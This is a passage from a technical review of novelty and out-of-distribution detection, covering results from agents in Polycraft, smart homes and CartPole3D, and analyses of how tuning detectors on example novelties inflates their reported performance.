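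### The full agent in Polycraft

Goel and colleagues ran each of their 288 novelties in three trials of 50 episodes, for 864 trials in all. In each trial, the novelty started after 5 to 20 episodes.

Their basic agent is symbolic. The game gives it a list of facts about the objects and characters around it, and it raises an alarm when a fact doesn't fit its knowledge or an action has an unexpected effect. To this the team added an actor model, a set of neural networks that learn how other characters normally behave and flag unlikely actions. Another addition, the executor learner, uses trial and error to find a new way of doing something when an action stops working. The full agent has both additions. The vision agent reports only novelties that it detects in camera pictures. Misses are the remainder after the two published shares:

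| Agent | Correctly detected | Early false alarm | Missed | Average delay in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 83.3% | 3.2% | 13.5% | 0.69 |
| Symbolic + actor model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 0.58 |
| Symbolic + executor learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 13.0% | 0.76 |
| Full | 88.7% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 0.39 |
| Vision | 56.6% | 34.1% | 9.3% | 3.44 |

The vision agent's low score comes almost entirely from false alarms. It missed no more trials than the full agent did.

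The symbolic agent's task is easier because the game names every object for it. It correctly detected the novelty, without any delay, in 95.9% of trials with new objects, but in only 61.1% of those in which a familiar character did something new and 70.0% of those in which a character had a new goal. In one novelty, a rival starts by mining diamonds. The symbolic agent misses this because every fact on its list still looks normal. Adding the actor model, which flags mining diamonds so early as unlikely, raised the score for new goals to 95.6%.

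### Known and hidden novelties in Polycraft

In an appendix, Goel and colleagues split the results of four agents into known and unknown novelties:

| Agent | Correct, known | Correct, unknown | Missed, known | Missed, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 83.8% | 79.9% | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| Symbolic + actor model | 84.6% | 89.5% | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| Symbolic + executor learner | 85.9% | 81.0% | 11.6% | 17.1% |
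| Full | 88.1% | 89.6% | 10.2% | 8.9% |

The symbolic agent scored 3.9 points lower on unknown novelties than on known ones, and the full agent scored 1.5 points higher. We can infer little about the effect of secrecy from these differences, because the two groups contain different kinds of novelty. All the unknown novelties are environments, goals or events, the categories of the third phase. Goel and colleagues explain that a larger share of the unknown novelties involve other characters, which favours agents with the actor model. The symbolic agent's scores range from 61% to 96% across the ten categories, so a different choice of categories could easily have produced a four-point gap in either direction.

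The unknown group probably includes some novelties that the developers had already seen. The published percentages are consistent with about 30 novelties in each of the group's three categories, or about 90 in total. The symbolic agent's average over those categories is 79.8%, almost exactly its score for the whole group. Only 72 of the 288 novelties were hidden, which suggests that the developers had seen the other 18 or so in the group.

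The symbolic agent's gap could also be due to chance. With about 590 trials in one group and 270 in the other, it is only about 1.4 standard errors, and even that assumes the three trials of each novelty are independent. A fairer test would compare known and hidden novelties from the same category, but the published tables do not include this comparison. They also do not separate known from hidden novelties for the vision agent, so there is no result here to compare with the drop in precision in the separate two-round vision test.

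### How false alarms build up over a trial

A detector that rarely raises a false alarm in any one episode can still spoil many trials. If F is the false-positive rate per episode and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n normal episodes is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

| Normal episodes | F = 0.2% | F = 0.5% | F = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 18.3% |
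| 15 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 26.1% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 9.5% | 33.2% |

In three trials without novelty, Goel and colleagues' agent with the actor model raised false alarms in 3 of 150 episodes, or 2%. At that rate, about 22% of trials with 5 to 20 normal episodes should have had an early false alarm. The measured share was 6.1%, which corresponds to about 0.5% per episode.

Three false alarms are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 5.7%, which just includes 0.5%. The errors may also have clustered, since all three fell in two of the trials, and clustered errors spoil fewer trials than the same number spread evenly.

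A separate test of the actor model, on novelties known to the developers, points to an even lower false-positive rate. The model had 99.7% precision and 57.3% recall on roughly equal numbers of normal and novel episodes, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.17% per episode. At that rate, 2.5% of trials would have at least one false positive over 15 normal episodes, close to the measured 2.9%. Goel and colleagues describe the 2% from the trials without novelty as consistent with this test, but they seem to be comparing it with the 2.9%, which is a share of trials, not episodes.

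Even the 6.1% figure may not be stable. The full agent contains the same actor model, yet only 1.6% of its trials had an early false alarm. The executor learner is unlikely to explain the difference, because it acts only after other ways of handling a novelty have failed. The team ran each agent through the full test only once. They report that results vary more for agents with the actor model, because small chance events, such as where a broken object lands, can trigger its neural networks.

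The vision agent's 34.1% would correspond to about 3.4% per episode. In the two-round test, the visual detector raised a false alarm in 29.5% of normal episodes, a rate that would have spoilt more than 99% of trials with 15 normal episodes. Either the vision agent used a stricter threshold in the full test or its false alarms were concentrated in certain trials.

An agent that ignored the game and raised alarms at random in 3.4% of episodes would get about 48% of trials right, because its first alarm would often come after the novelty began. The vision agent's score of 56.6% is not far above that, but its correct alarms came an average of 3.4 episodes after the novelty began, compared with about 14 episodes for random alarms, so most of its correct detections were probably real. For a detector with many false alarms, the share of correctly detected trials therefore means little without the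 detection delay.

Outside a test, the normal period may last much longer than 20 episodes. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per episode has an 86% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 1,000 normal episodes.

### Smart homes and a balancing pole

*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues) describes tests of an agent that tries to recognise a resident's activity, such as cooking or sleeping, from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. Each trial covers 200 days of data generated from recordings of real homes, and the novelty begins between day 30 and day 50. The developers learnt what the novelties were only after the evaluation.

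Their system, OTACON, learns a probability model of normal sensor data. It then computes the surprisal of each new reading, the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, so unlikely readings get high values. A second procedure looks for a lasting change in surprisal and raises the alarm. There were 90 trials for each kind of novelty:

| What changes | Correctly detected | Early false alarm | Missed | Average delay in days |
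|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensors work | 16.7% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 103.0 |
| The resident's routine shifts | 94.4% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 13.5 |
| Another resident's behaviour is mixed in | 90.0% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 6.5 |
| One room's sensors stop working | 16.7% | 1.1% | 82.2% | 95.2 |
| Visitors arrive | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Motion sensors trigger at random | 56.7% | 11.1% | 32.2% | 36.5 |
| The resident pretends to go out | 86.7% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 18.7 |
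| Daily activities speed up | 22.2% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 48.2 |

Overall, OTACON correctly detected the novelty in 59% of trials, missed it in 37% and raised an early false alarm in 3%. Extra sensors, disabled sensors and faster activities accounted for 219 of its 269 misses. Holder and colleagues point out that these changes barely affected how well it recognised activities, so it had little need to adapt to them. In trials without these three changes, it correctly detected the novelty 84% of the time.

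*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent for CartPole3D, a three-dimensional version of the pole-balancing task CartPole in which balls move around the cart. The agent tracks 64 quantities, including starting positions, speeds and errors in its own predictions. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to judge whether a reading is too extreme for the normal world. A separate team changed features such as the number of balls, their stickiness or whether they attacked the cart, and kept the tests hidden from the agent's developers.

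The WOW agent detected nearly 100% of the novelties that were not a "nuisance", and many of those that were. A nuisance novelty is a significant change by the evaluators' measure, but it leaves the agent's performance within two standard deviations of normal. Excluding these novelties is reasonable if detection is meant to protect the agent's performance, but it means the near-100% score can't be compared with one that counts every novelty.

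### Do symbolic and learned detectors fail differently?

Symbolic detectors might be expected to fail on hidden novelties by missing them, because they react only to changes that their facts and rules can express. Learned detectors give every case a score that varies even when the world is normal, so false alarms might be their main problem. The results support only the idea about symbolic detectors:

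| Detector | Type | Missed | Early false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Monopoly | Symbolic | 26.2% of novelties | 0% |
| Thai and colleagues, hard relation novelties | Symbolic | 20% | 0% |
| Goel and colleagues, symbolic agent | Symbolic | 13.5% | 3.2% |
| Goel and colleagues, vision agent | Learned | 9.3% | 34.1% |
| Holder and colleagues, OTACON | Learned | 37.4% | 3.3% |

OTACON learns its model from data, yet it missed the novelty in eleven trials for every one it spoilt with a false alarm. Goel and colleagues' actor model, tested alone on known novelties, similarly missed the novelty in 32% of trials and spoilt 3% with false alarms. A detector that learns its model need not raise many false alarms if its threshold is strict enough.

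The symbolic agents also had better input. Polycraft gave its symbolic agent the correct names and positions of objects, while the vision agent had only camera images. A symbolic detector that relied on a camera to identify objects would misidentify some of them, and might then raise many more false alarms.

How much the normal data vary also matters. Holder and colleagues compared OTACON with two standard drift detectors, one that detects a rise in the classifier's errors and one that detects changes in individual features of the sensor data. With default settings, the error-based detector raised an early false alarm in every trial. After the team adjusted both detectors to the task, the error-based detector still raised early false alarms in an average of 87% of trials, and the feature-based one in 51%. Neither missed the novelty in more than about 1% of trials.

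The feature-based detector's false alarms depended heavily on the home. It raised an alarm before the novelty began in 9% to 14% of trials for each of the three kinds of novelty that used the first and second homes, and in 63% to 88% for each of the five that used the third and fourth. These early alarms cannot be reactions to the novelty, so the difference must come from the normal data or from how well the detector's settings suited them. When motion sensors in the second home were triggered at random, this simple detector correctly detected the novelty in 90% of trials, compared with 57% for OTACON.

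### Novelties that appear only when the agent acts

Some misses occur because the agent does not trigger the novel behavior, rather than because of a threshold. In one Polycraft novelty, a rival offers to trade if the agent approaches it but otherwise behaves as usual. The actor model never detects this version because there is nothing unusual to observe until the agent interacts with the rival. It quickly detects another version, in which the rival always acts like a trader.

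Thai and colleagues give the same explanation for the 20% of hard relation novelties that their agent missed. Their example is a rule that a player must improve all the properties of a colour group equally. If the rule applies only to the green group, the agent can discover it only by owning all the green properties, which are among the hardest to collect because they cost so much. In some trials it never collected them all. The missing evidence also explains how the agent could have no false alarms and still miss novelties that its rules could express.

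In Polycraft's interaction category, which includes traders who are sometimes busy when the player approaches, the symbolic agent correctly detected the novelty in 64.2% of trials. Adding the actor model, the executor learner or both raised the score to between 64.8% and 68.5%. A more sensitive detector can't help when an agent's observations are the same with and without the novelty. The agent would have to try more actions, including some its task doesn't require. Goel and colleagues attribute some of their agent's misses to the fact that it prioritizes making the pogo stick and limits the time it spends exploring.

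### What false alarms cost the agent

In Polycraft, every action the agent takes to investigate a false alarm lowers its score. Adding the actor model to the symbolic agent raised the share of trials with an early false alarm from 3.2% to 6.1%. After the novelty began, the agent made its pogo stick in 64.0% of episodes, down from 64.4% without the actor model. Goel and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra false alarms, though a change this small in a single run could also be chance.

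The full agent had the best detection score and the fewest early false alarms, but it completed the task in only 61.9% of episodes, less often than any of the simpler versions. The version with only the executor learner completed it in 66.6%. According to Goel and colleagues, the learner's experiments change the world, other characters respond, and the actor model flags their responses as new. The agent loses time investigating these responses too. Because these alarms come after the real novelty has begun, they do not count as early false alarms or affect the detection score.

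An agent can detect one type of novelty more reliably than another and still perform worse on it. The symbolic agent correctly detected 92.2% of trials with environment novelties but made the pogo stick in only 41.1% of the episodes that contained them. When familiar characters took new actions, it detected 61.1% of trials but succeeded in 94.4% of episodes. These rates can differ because an agent may have no way to overcome a change it detects, and some changes it misses don't interfere with its task.

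The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what the agent does next. In the smart homes, OTACON responds to an alarm by retraining its activity classifier, but only if the classifier's performance has dropped. Holder and colleagues compared it with a system that retrained every day whether or not anything had changed, and the two recognised activities about equally well. The daily system had an advantage, because it received correct labels from the start, while OTACON received them only after raising an alarm. When labels and computing time are readily available, an unnecessary retraining does little harm, and an agent may not need an accurate alarm.

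## Does tuning a detector on example novelties teach it novelty or only the examples?

A detector tuned on example novelties can learn mainly to recognise those examples. Lee and Kang, in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear detector to classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its average AUROC was 98.91% on novelties from the same dataset as the examples, but 91.65% on novelties from a dataset that supplied no examples. With classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the average fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, lower than the score of a detector with no tuning.

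The agents tested in Monopoly and Polycraft differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the examples. Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because researchers can keep the normal and test images the same and change only the source of the example novelties.

### What developers tune after training

Many detectors are added to an already trained classifier. The classifier turns an image into several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, and the detector computes a novelty score from them. The classifier stays fixed, whereas outlier exposure uses the example novelties to train the network.

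The smallest adjustment is a single constant. The detector in *MahaVar* (2026) starts from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the average of a class, relative to how much the features normally vary. A normal image is close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. The distances of a novel image vary less. The detector combines these two signals:

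score = distance to the nearest class − α × variance of the distances to all classes

Developers choose the constant α, which sets how much the variance counts.

Developers can also combine several scores and fit a weight for each. An even larger adjustment is to fit a direction in feature space, which means fitting a separate weight for every feature. The detector multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, so if the classifier has 1,000 features, developers must fit 1,000 weights.

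The example novelties often come from a benchmark such as OpenOOD, which supplies datasets for testing and designates one for tuning. A detector's default settings don't avoid the problem, because its designers tuned them too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) warns that the defaults usually suit classifiers trained in a standard way and can bias comparisons on other classifiers.

### What a held-out sample can't reveal

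Developers normally test a detector on example novelties that they held back when fitting it. Suppose they have several thousand photographs of textures, such as woven cloth and cracked mud, and they fit the detector on half of them and test it on the other half. A detector that had memorised individual photographs would do badly on the second half, but one that had learnt to recognise texture photographs would do well, even if it could not detect any other novelty.

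Neural networks can easily learn to recognise a dataset. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that they could identify which of three large image collections a held-out picture came from with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) used a million training images from each of the same collections and got 82.0%. To find out which features distinguish the datasets, it then repeated the test on altered images, such as depth maps, which keep the shapes in a scene but remove the texture. All three collections contain varied pictures from the internet, so a dataset limited to textures or house numbers is presumably even easier to recognise.

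In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) tested detectors on outliers from a different dataset than the one used to train them. They used three datasets at a time. For example, the normal data might be handwritten digits, the example outliers pictures of clothes, and the test outliers printed letters. They trained an ordinary two-class image classifier to separate the normal data from the example outliers, which it did almost perfectly. When they tested it on outliers from the third dataset instead, its average accuracy fell to 68%. Half of the test images were normal, so guessing would have given 50%.

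Almost all the new errors were probably missed outliers. The normal images still came from the same source, and the classifier had recognised nearly all of them before. If it still did, an accuracy of 68% means it caught only about 36% of the new outliers. A detector that fits its examples too closely therefore loses recall first, and its precision falls only because it raises fewer correct alarms.

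Shafaei and colleagues compared 46 pairs of datasets with 308 sets of three. The usual two-dataset test exaggerated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the example outliers. The best method overall, ODIN, averaged below 80% accuracy when the test outliers came from a third dataset. Each method used the example outliers to set its threshold as well as any other constants, so these figures combine the effects of both. An unsuitable threshold lowers accuracy even if the detector still ranks novel cases above normal ones.

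### Holding out a whole dataset

Lee and Kang removed the effect of the threshold by using the AUROC, and measured how the loss changes as developers fit more of the detector. They split the normal images and each novelty dataset into halves, then tested every fit in two ways:

- **Same source.** They fitted the detector on one half of a novelty dataset and tested it on the other half.
- **Unseen source.** They fitted it on halves of all the other novelty datasets and tested it on the same images as before.

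The inflation is the difference between the two AUROCs. Both fits used the same normal images, so the difference comes only from the choice of example novelties.

They ran the test on 11 public ImageNet classifiers with five novelty datasets, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times, with six novelty datasets. For comparison, they designed VarRatio, a score with no constant to tune. It is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest class minus the logarithm of the variance.

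| What they fitted | Numbers fitted | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, unseen source | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| The constant α | 1 | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Weights for 13 scores | 13 | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| A network on 13 scores | about 140,000 | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
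| Weights for all features | about 1,000 | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| A network on all features | about 660,000 | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

On ImageNet, fitting a weight for every feature improved on the untuned score by 9.8 points in the usual test, but by only 2.5 points on novelties from an unseen source. The examples taught the detector something about novelty in general, though much less than the usual test suggested. On CIFAR-100, the same fit added 13.7 points in the usual test but lowered the score by 6.1 points on novelties from an unseen source.

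The inflation was positive for every novelty dataset. For the linear fit on ImageNet features, it ranged from 2.8 points for OpenImage-O to 15.1 points for SSB-hard, the novelty dataset that most resembles the normal images.

When Lee and Kang chose α on OpenOOD's designated tuning dataset, the average AUROC was 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, within 0.02 points of what they got by choosing it on the other test datasets. The difference is small partly because tuning on the designated dataset already comes close to holding out whole sources. That dataset is also one of the test datasets, but the other four test datasets on ImageNet and five on CIFAR-100 have no influence on α. Choosing α on the same dataset used for testing inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, so even a single constant can fit its examples a little, though it is safer than a thousand weights.

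Moving a threshold does not change how a detector ranks cases. Goel and colleagues used known novelties only to set the threshold of their visual detector, so this kind of inflation probably did not cause its drop in precision.

### What the inflation does to alarms

Lee and Kang also measured misses with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images. The precision figures below apply their average rates to a base rate of 25%:

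| Detector | Novelties missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, weights for all features, same source | 5.0% | 86% |
| ImageNet, weights for all features, unseen source | 35.3% | 81% |
| ImageNet, no tuning | 41.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, weights for all features, same source | 26.2% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, weights for all features, unseen source | 79.8% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100, no tuning | 72.7% | 65% |

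On ImageNet, the tuned detector missed seven times as many novelties from an unseen source as from a seen one, but its precision fell by only five points, with the false-positive rate still at 5%. On CIFAR-100, the detector caught only a fifth of the novelties from an unseen source, and its precision fell much further.

### A formula for the inflation

For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive the inflation from the positions of the datasets in feature space. Suppose the features are shifted and rescaled so that normal images have their average at the origin and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let Δ be the vector from the origin to the average of the novelty dataset used in the test, and assume novel images are spread around their average in the same way as normal ones.

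A linear detector has a direction w and scores an image by how far along w it lies. It separates the novel images from the normal ones by

d′ = (w · Δ) / ‖w‖ = ‖Δ‖ × cos(angle between w and Δ)

This is the same d′ as before, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It is largest when w points straight along Δ, where the cosine is 1 and d′ = ‖Δ‖. A fit on samples of the test dataset finds this direction. A fit on other datasets finds the direction of their average instead. If that direction is at an angle θ to Δ, then d′ = ‖Δ‖ cos θ. Subtracting one from the other gives

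gap in d′ = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

In an invented example with two features, the developers have two example datasets, whose averages are at (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average of the two is (2, 0), so a direction fitted to both datasets lies along the horizontal axis. A new dataset has its average at (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 units from the origin.

- A fit on samples of the new dataset points straight at it, so d′ = 2 and the AUROC is 92%.
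- The fit on the two example datasets uses only the horizontal part, so d′ = 1.2 and the AUROC is 80%.
- The cosine is 1.2/2 = 0.6, and the formula gives a gap of 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, which is the difference between 2 and 1.2.

Splitting the new dataset in half would not reveal the gap. Both halves average near (1.2, 1.6), so a detector tuned on one half would have a d′ of about 2 on the other.

Lee and Kang compared the formula with the measured inflation for 274 combinations of ImageNet classifier and detector input. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the measured values were about 90% of the predicted ones overall. Developers can calculate the formula without fitting and testing a detector on each held-out dataset, but they need samples from the test dataset to know Δ. They can therefore use it to check whether their example novelties point in similar directions, but not to predict where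 a hidden novelty will lie.

### Class identity and the number of parameters

Shafaei and colleagues linked the problem to how much freedom a method has. Lee and Kang found that the kind of information a detector receives matters more than its number of fitted parameters. They gave the same 13 scores to networks of increasing size, from 13 fitted parameters to about 540,000. The inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the AUROC on unseen sources fell only from 90.15% to 89.81%.

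They then compared two versions of the same input, one unsorted and one sorted. Both list an image's distance to every class, along with one number for the overall size of its features. The unsorted version keeps the classes in a fixed order, so a detector can give the distance to "dog" its own weight. The sorted version orders the distances from smallest to largest, which hides the class each one belongs to. Both versions contain the same numbers, and a detector needs the same number of weights for either.

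| Input | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, unseen source | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted distances | 98.44% | 90.11% | 92.95% | 76.12% |
| Sorted distances | 92.05% | 88.94% | 86.85% | 80.02% |

On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with unsorted distances and 3.1 with sorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8 points, respectively. It was larger with unsorted distances for all 17 architectures.

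This happens because sorting the distances hides which class each one belongs to. Suppose the images in one novelty dataset look a little like dogs and those in another look a little like boats. In the unsorted list, the first dataset has a low distance to "dog" and the second has a low distance to "boat", so their arrows point in different directions. After sorting, both have one fairly low distance followed by higher ones, and their arrows nearly coincide. The average cosine was 0.91 across all the inputs that hid class identity and 0.42 across those that revealed it.

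Hiding class identity can reduce the inflation even when the novelties are farther from the normal data. With the 13 scores, which do not reveal class identity, the average novelty dataset is 1.61 units from the normal data, with a cosine of 0.891. With 13 random mixtures of the features, which do reveal it, the distance is 0.55 units and the cosine is 0.403. The gap predicted from these averages is 0.18 for the scores and 0.33 for the mixtures, and the measured gaps were 0.17 and 0.41.

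Comparing sorted and unsorted lists doesn't fully isolate the effect of hiding class identity, because sorting also adds useful information. It always puts the distance to the nearest class first, and that distance is a useful sign of novelty. A linear detector can give it its own weight in a sorted list, but can't pick it out of an unsorted one.

Less inflation doesn't necessarily mean a better detector, either. Unsorted distances produced more inflation whether Lee and Kang chose the penalty on large weights from the examples or fixed it in advance. When they chose it from the examples, unsorted distances did better with an unseen source on ImageNet, for nine of the 11 classifiers, but worse on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet result reversed when they fixed the penalty in advance.

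The paper lists several limits. Its experiments covered only linear fits and one type of network, on two benchmarks. The formula assumes a linear score and equal spread, so it applies to the networks only by analogy, and it does not explain why some inputs reveal more about class identity than others. It also describes ideal fits on unlimited data. With real samples, the measured gap ranged from three-quarters to five-thirds of the prediction. Only the CIFAR-100 training could be repeated with different random seeds, because the ImageNet classifiers were already trained.

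### More kinds of example

Fitting a detector on several kinds of novelty reduces the problem. Lee and Kang varied the number of datasets in the fit and always tested on another one:

| Datasets in the fit | ImageNet, unsorted | ImageNet, sorted | CIFAR-100, unsorted | CIFAR-100, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.80% | 88.27% | 67.02% | 76.40% |
| 2 | 87.90% | 88.72% | 70.56% | 78.37% |
| 3 | 89.34% | 88.85% | 72.93% | 79.27% |
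| 4 | 90.11% | 88.94% | 74.59% | 79.73% |
| 5 | – | – | 76.12% | 80.02% |

On ImageNet, sorting the distances to hide class identity gave the better detector with one or two example datasets. With three or more, leaving the distances unsorted worked better and also beat the untuned score of 89.13%. On CIFAR-100, neither version reached the untuned score of 80.84%, even with five datasets. The AUROC was still rising when all the available datasets had been used, so these benchmarks can't show how many would be enough.

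These results support Shafaei and colleagues' advice to tune on the widest variety of outliers available. They also give developers with only one or two kinds of example a reason to prefer a detector that needs no tuning.

### How much the choice of examples matters

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading detectors on different datasets from OpenOOD. The results varied so much with the tuning dataset that the detectors' ranking changed. Researchers could therefore report a different detector as the best just by tuning on other examples.

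They also compared ways to tune a detector when no example novelties are available. One is to use images of random noise. Another is to use adversarial images, which are normal images with small changes calculated to mislead the classifier. Their own method uses some of the classifier's normal classes as stand-ins for novelties. These are the average AUROCs over six novelty datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data:

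| Detector | Constants | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

KNN scores an image by its distance to the Kth nearest training image, and developers tune only K. The other four methods change the classifier's features before computing a score. ReAct caps high values, ASH removes low ones, and VRA and PLF reshape the whole range.

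The two detectors with the most constants varied most, by 12 or 13 points. KNN hardly varied, and it had the highest average whichever examples it was tuned on. But some detectors with only one constant did vary. ReAct varied by four points, and ASH's average was steady but its results on individual datasets changed widely, with AUROC on handwritten digits ranging from 73.8% to 83.1%. The finding that a single constant can be tuned safely comes from one type of detector and a designated dataset of real photographs, so it may not hold for other detectors or for artificial examples such as noise.

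### Tuning on the classifier's own classes

Mondal and colleagues create stand-ins for novelties by removing some classes from the training data and training a new copy of the classifier on the rest, so that the removed classes are new to that copy. With CIFAR-100, they remove between 5 and 40 of the 100 classes and make ten random selections for each number. They look for the constants that best separate removed from remaining classes on average, then use those constants with the original classifier.

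The removed images come from the same collection as the normal ones, so a detector can't tell them apart by recognising a different camera, image size or editing style. But they represent only one kind of novelty, new classes from a familiar source.

Mondal and colleagues describe the results as generally comparable to tuning on OpenOOD's designated dataset, which is true for most of the comparisons on CIFAR-100, but the differences on ImageNet are larger. PLF improved from 76.8% to 78.1% on novelties that resemble the normal images and fell from 95.3% to 91.9% on those that differ more. VRA fell by two to three points on both. Some of the advantage of OpenOOD's tuning dataset may be inflation, since it comes from the same source, OpenImage-O, as one of the three test datasets of novelties that differ more.

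When Lee and Kang tried the method for choosing α on CIFAR-100, the resulting detector did worse than the untuned VarRatio, and the chosen value varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes they removed. The method also takes a lot of computing because each selection of classes requires training another classifier. Mondal and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks, which are older and take less computing than the transformers behind many current models.

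### Settings chosen on the reported test

Some researchers choose a detector's settings using the same novelties on which they report its performance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tests detectors on skin images with ink marks and other artefacts, and uses the settings that work best for each type of artefact. This shows what a detector can achieve with ideal tuning, but developers would not know which settings to use for an artefact they had not seen. The choice of settings can also change the conclusion. With features from most layers of the network, a Mahalanobis detector detected red ink better than purple or black ink, but with some settings the difference disappeared.

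The same problem affects tests of open-world agents. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested agents in a version of the video game Angry Birds, where the player fires birds at pigs. Their eight novelties included reversed gravity and a fan that blows objects off course. The agents had no novelty detector, so the team added one that raises an alarm when the share of levels an agent passes changes by more than a threshold.

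They tried 12 combinations of method, threshold and number of recent levels to compare. For each agent, they reported the share of correctly detected trials from the combination that scored highest. The averages were 45% for the agents Datalab and Eagle's Wing, 15% for Pig Shooter, and 28% for an agent that shot at random.

Tuning a detector by choosing the setting with the most correct detections can favour a setting whose false alarms happen to be well timed. The random agent's score shows this danger because, as Gamage and colleagues explain, its alarms came at random points in a trial.

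The tuning probably did not raise the other scores by much. Each agent played 1,600 trials, choosing among 12 combinations of settings leaves little room to fit chance variation, and the same combination was best for all three non-random agents. The tuning also can't explain why human players correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, because it could only have helped the agents. The humans' test was easier in one respect, because they played at most four normal levels before the novelty, while the agents played up to 40. To measure the tuning's effect, the team could choose the settings on seven of the novelties, test them on the eighth, and repeat this with each novelty held out in turn.

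## Does training on example anomalies help against other kinds?

Training a network on example anomalies usually helps it detect similar ones, but it can make the network worse at detecting others. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) trained a detector to treat pictures of tops as normal. Adding 600 labelled pictures of shirts to the training data raised the share of pullovers it caught from 13% to 90%, but lowered the share of boots it caught from 92% to 29%.

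The detectors in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* left the classifier's features fixed. Training on example anomalies changes those features, which may add signs of novelty or remove existing ones.

### How outlier exposure works

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed training a classifier against a large auxiliary set of outliers. They hoped that it would then detect outliers from other sources too. For a classifier with K classes, the method works like this:

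1. For a normal image, the loss is the usual one, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
2. For an auxiliary outlier, no class is correct. The loss is the average of −log p over all K classes, which is lowest when every class gets the same probability, 1/K.
3. Training minimises the normal loss plus λ times the outlier loss, where the constant λ sets how much the outliers count.
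4. After training, the detector raises an alarm when the network's highest class probability is too low.
5. The test uses outlier datasets that played no part in training.

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives a picture of a jukebox a 91% probability of being a truck and 1% for each other class. The outlier loss is 4.15. If it gives every class 10%, the loss falls to 2.30, the lowest possible value. Training the network to reduce this loss on many such pictures teaches it to spread probability more evenly across its classes when a picture belongs to none of them.

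Auxiliary images must be chosen carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues released 300,000 of them with their code, after removing any that belonged to the classes of CIFAR-100 or of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. They also removed images from the classes of Places and LSUN, two collections of scenes that often serve as test novelties.

### Large gains on small benchmarks

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared outlier exposure with ordinary training. Both methods took the novelty score from the classifier's highest logit, its raw output for a class before conversion to a probability. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC over six outlier datasets from 94.4% to 98.6%. AUROC rose on all six, including house numbers (94.5% to 99.2%), textures (91.5% to 98.8%) and scenes from Places365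 (91.6% to 97.3%).

They also trained classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and used the remaining classes as novelties. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 92.5% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 81.3% to 80.2% on TinyImageNet, a more varied collection. One possible reason is that the auxiliary images included some of TinyImageNet's normal classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues had not filtered out. Outlier exposure would have taught the network to be unsure about those classes.

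A network trained to make low-confidence predictions on 300,000 varied pictures can evidently do the same on scenes and textures that were not in its training data, so these gains do not come from memorising the test images. But removing the test classes from the auxiliary data does not make it very different from the test data, since both still consist of everyday pictures from the internet. The ten CIFAR-10 classes also cover only a few animals and vehicles, so almost any random picture is a reasonable example of what lies outside them.

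### What happens with larger benchmarks

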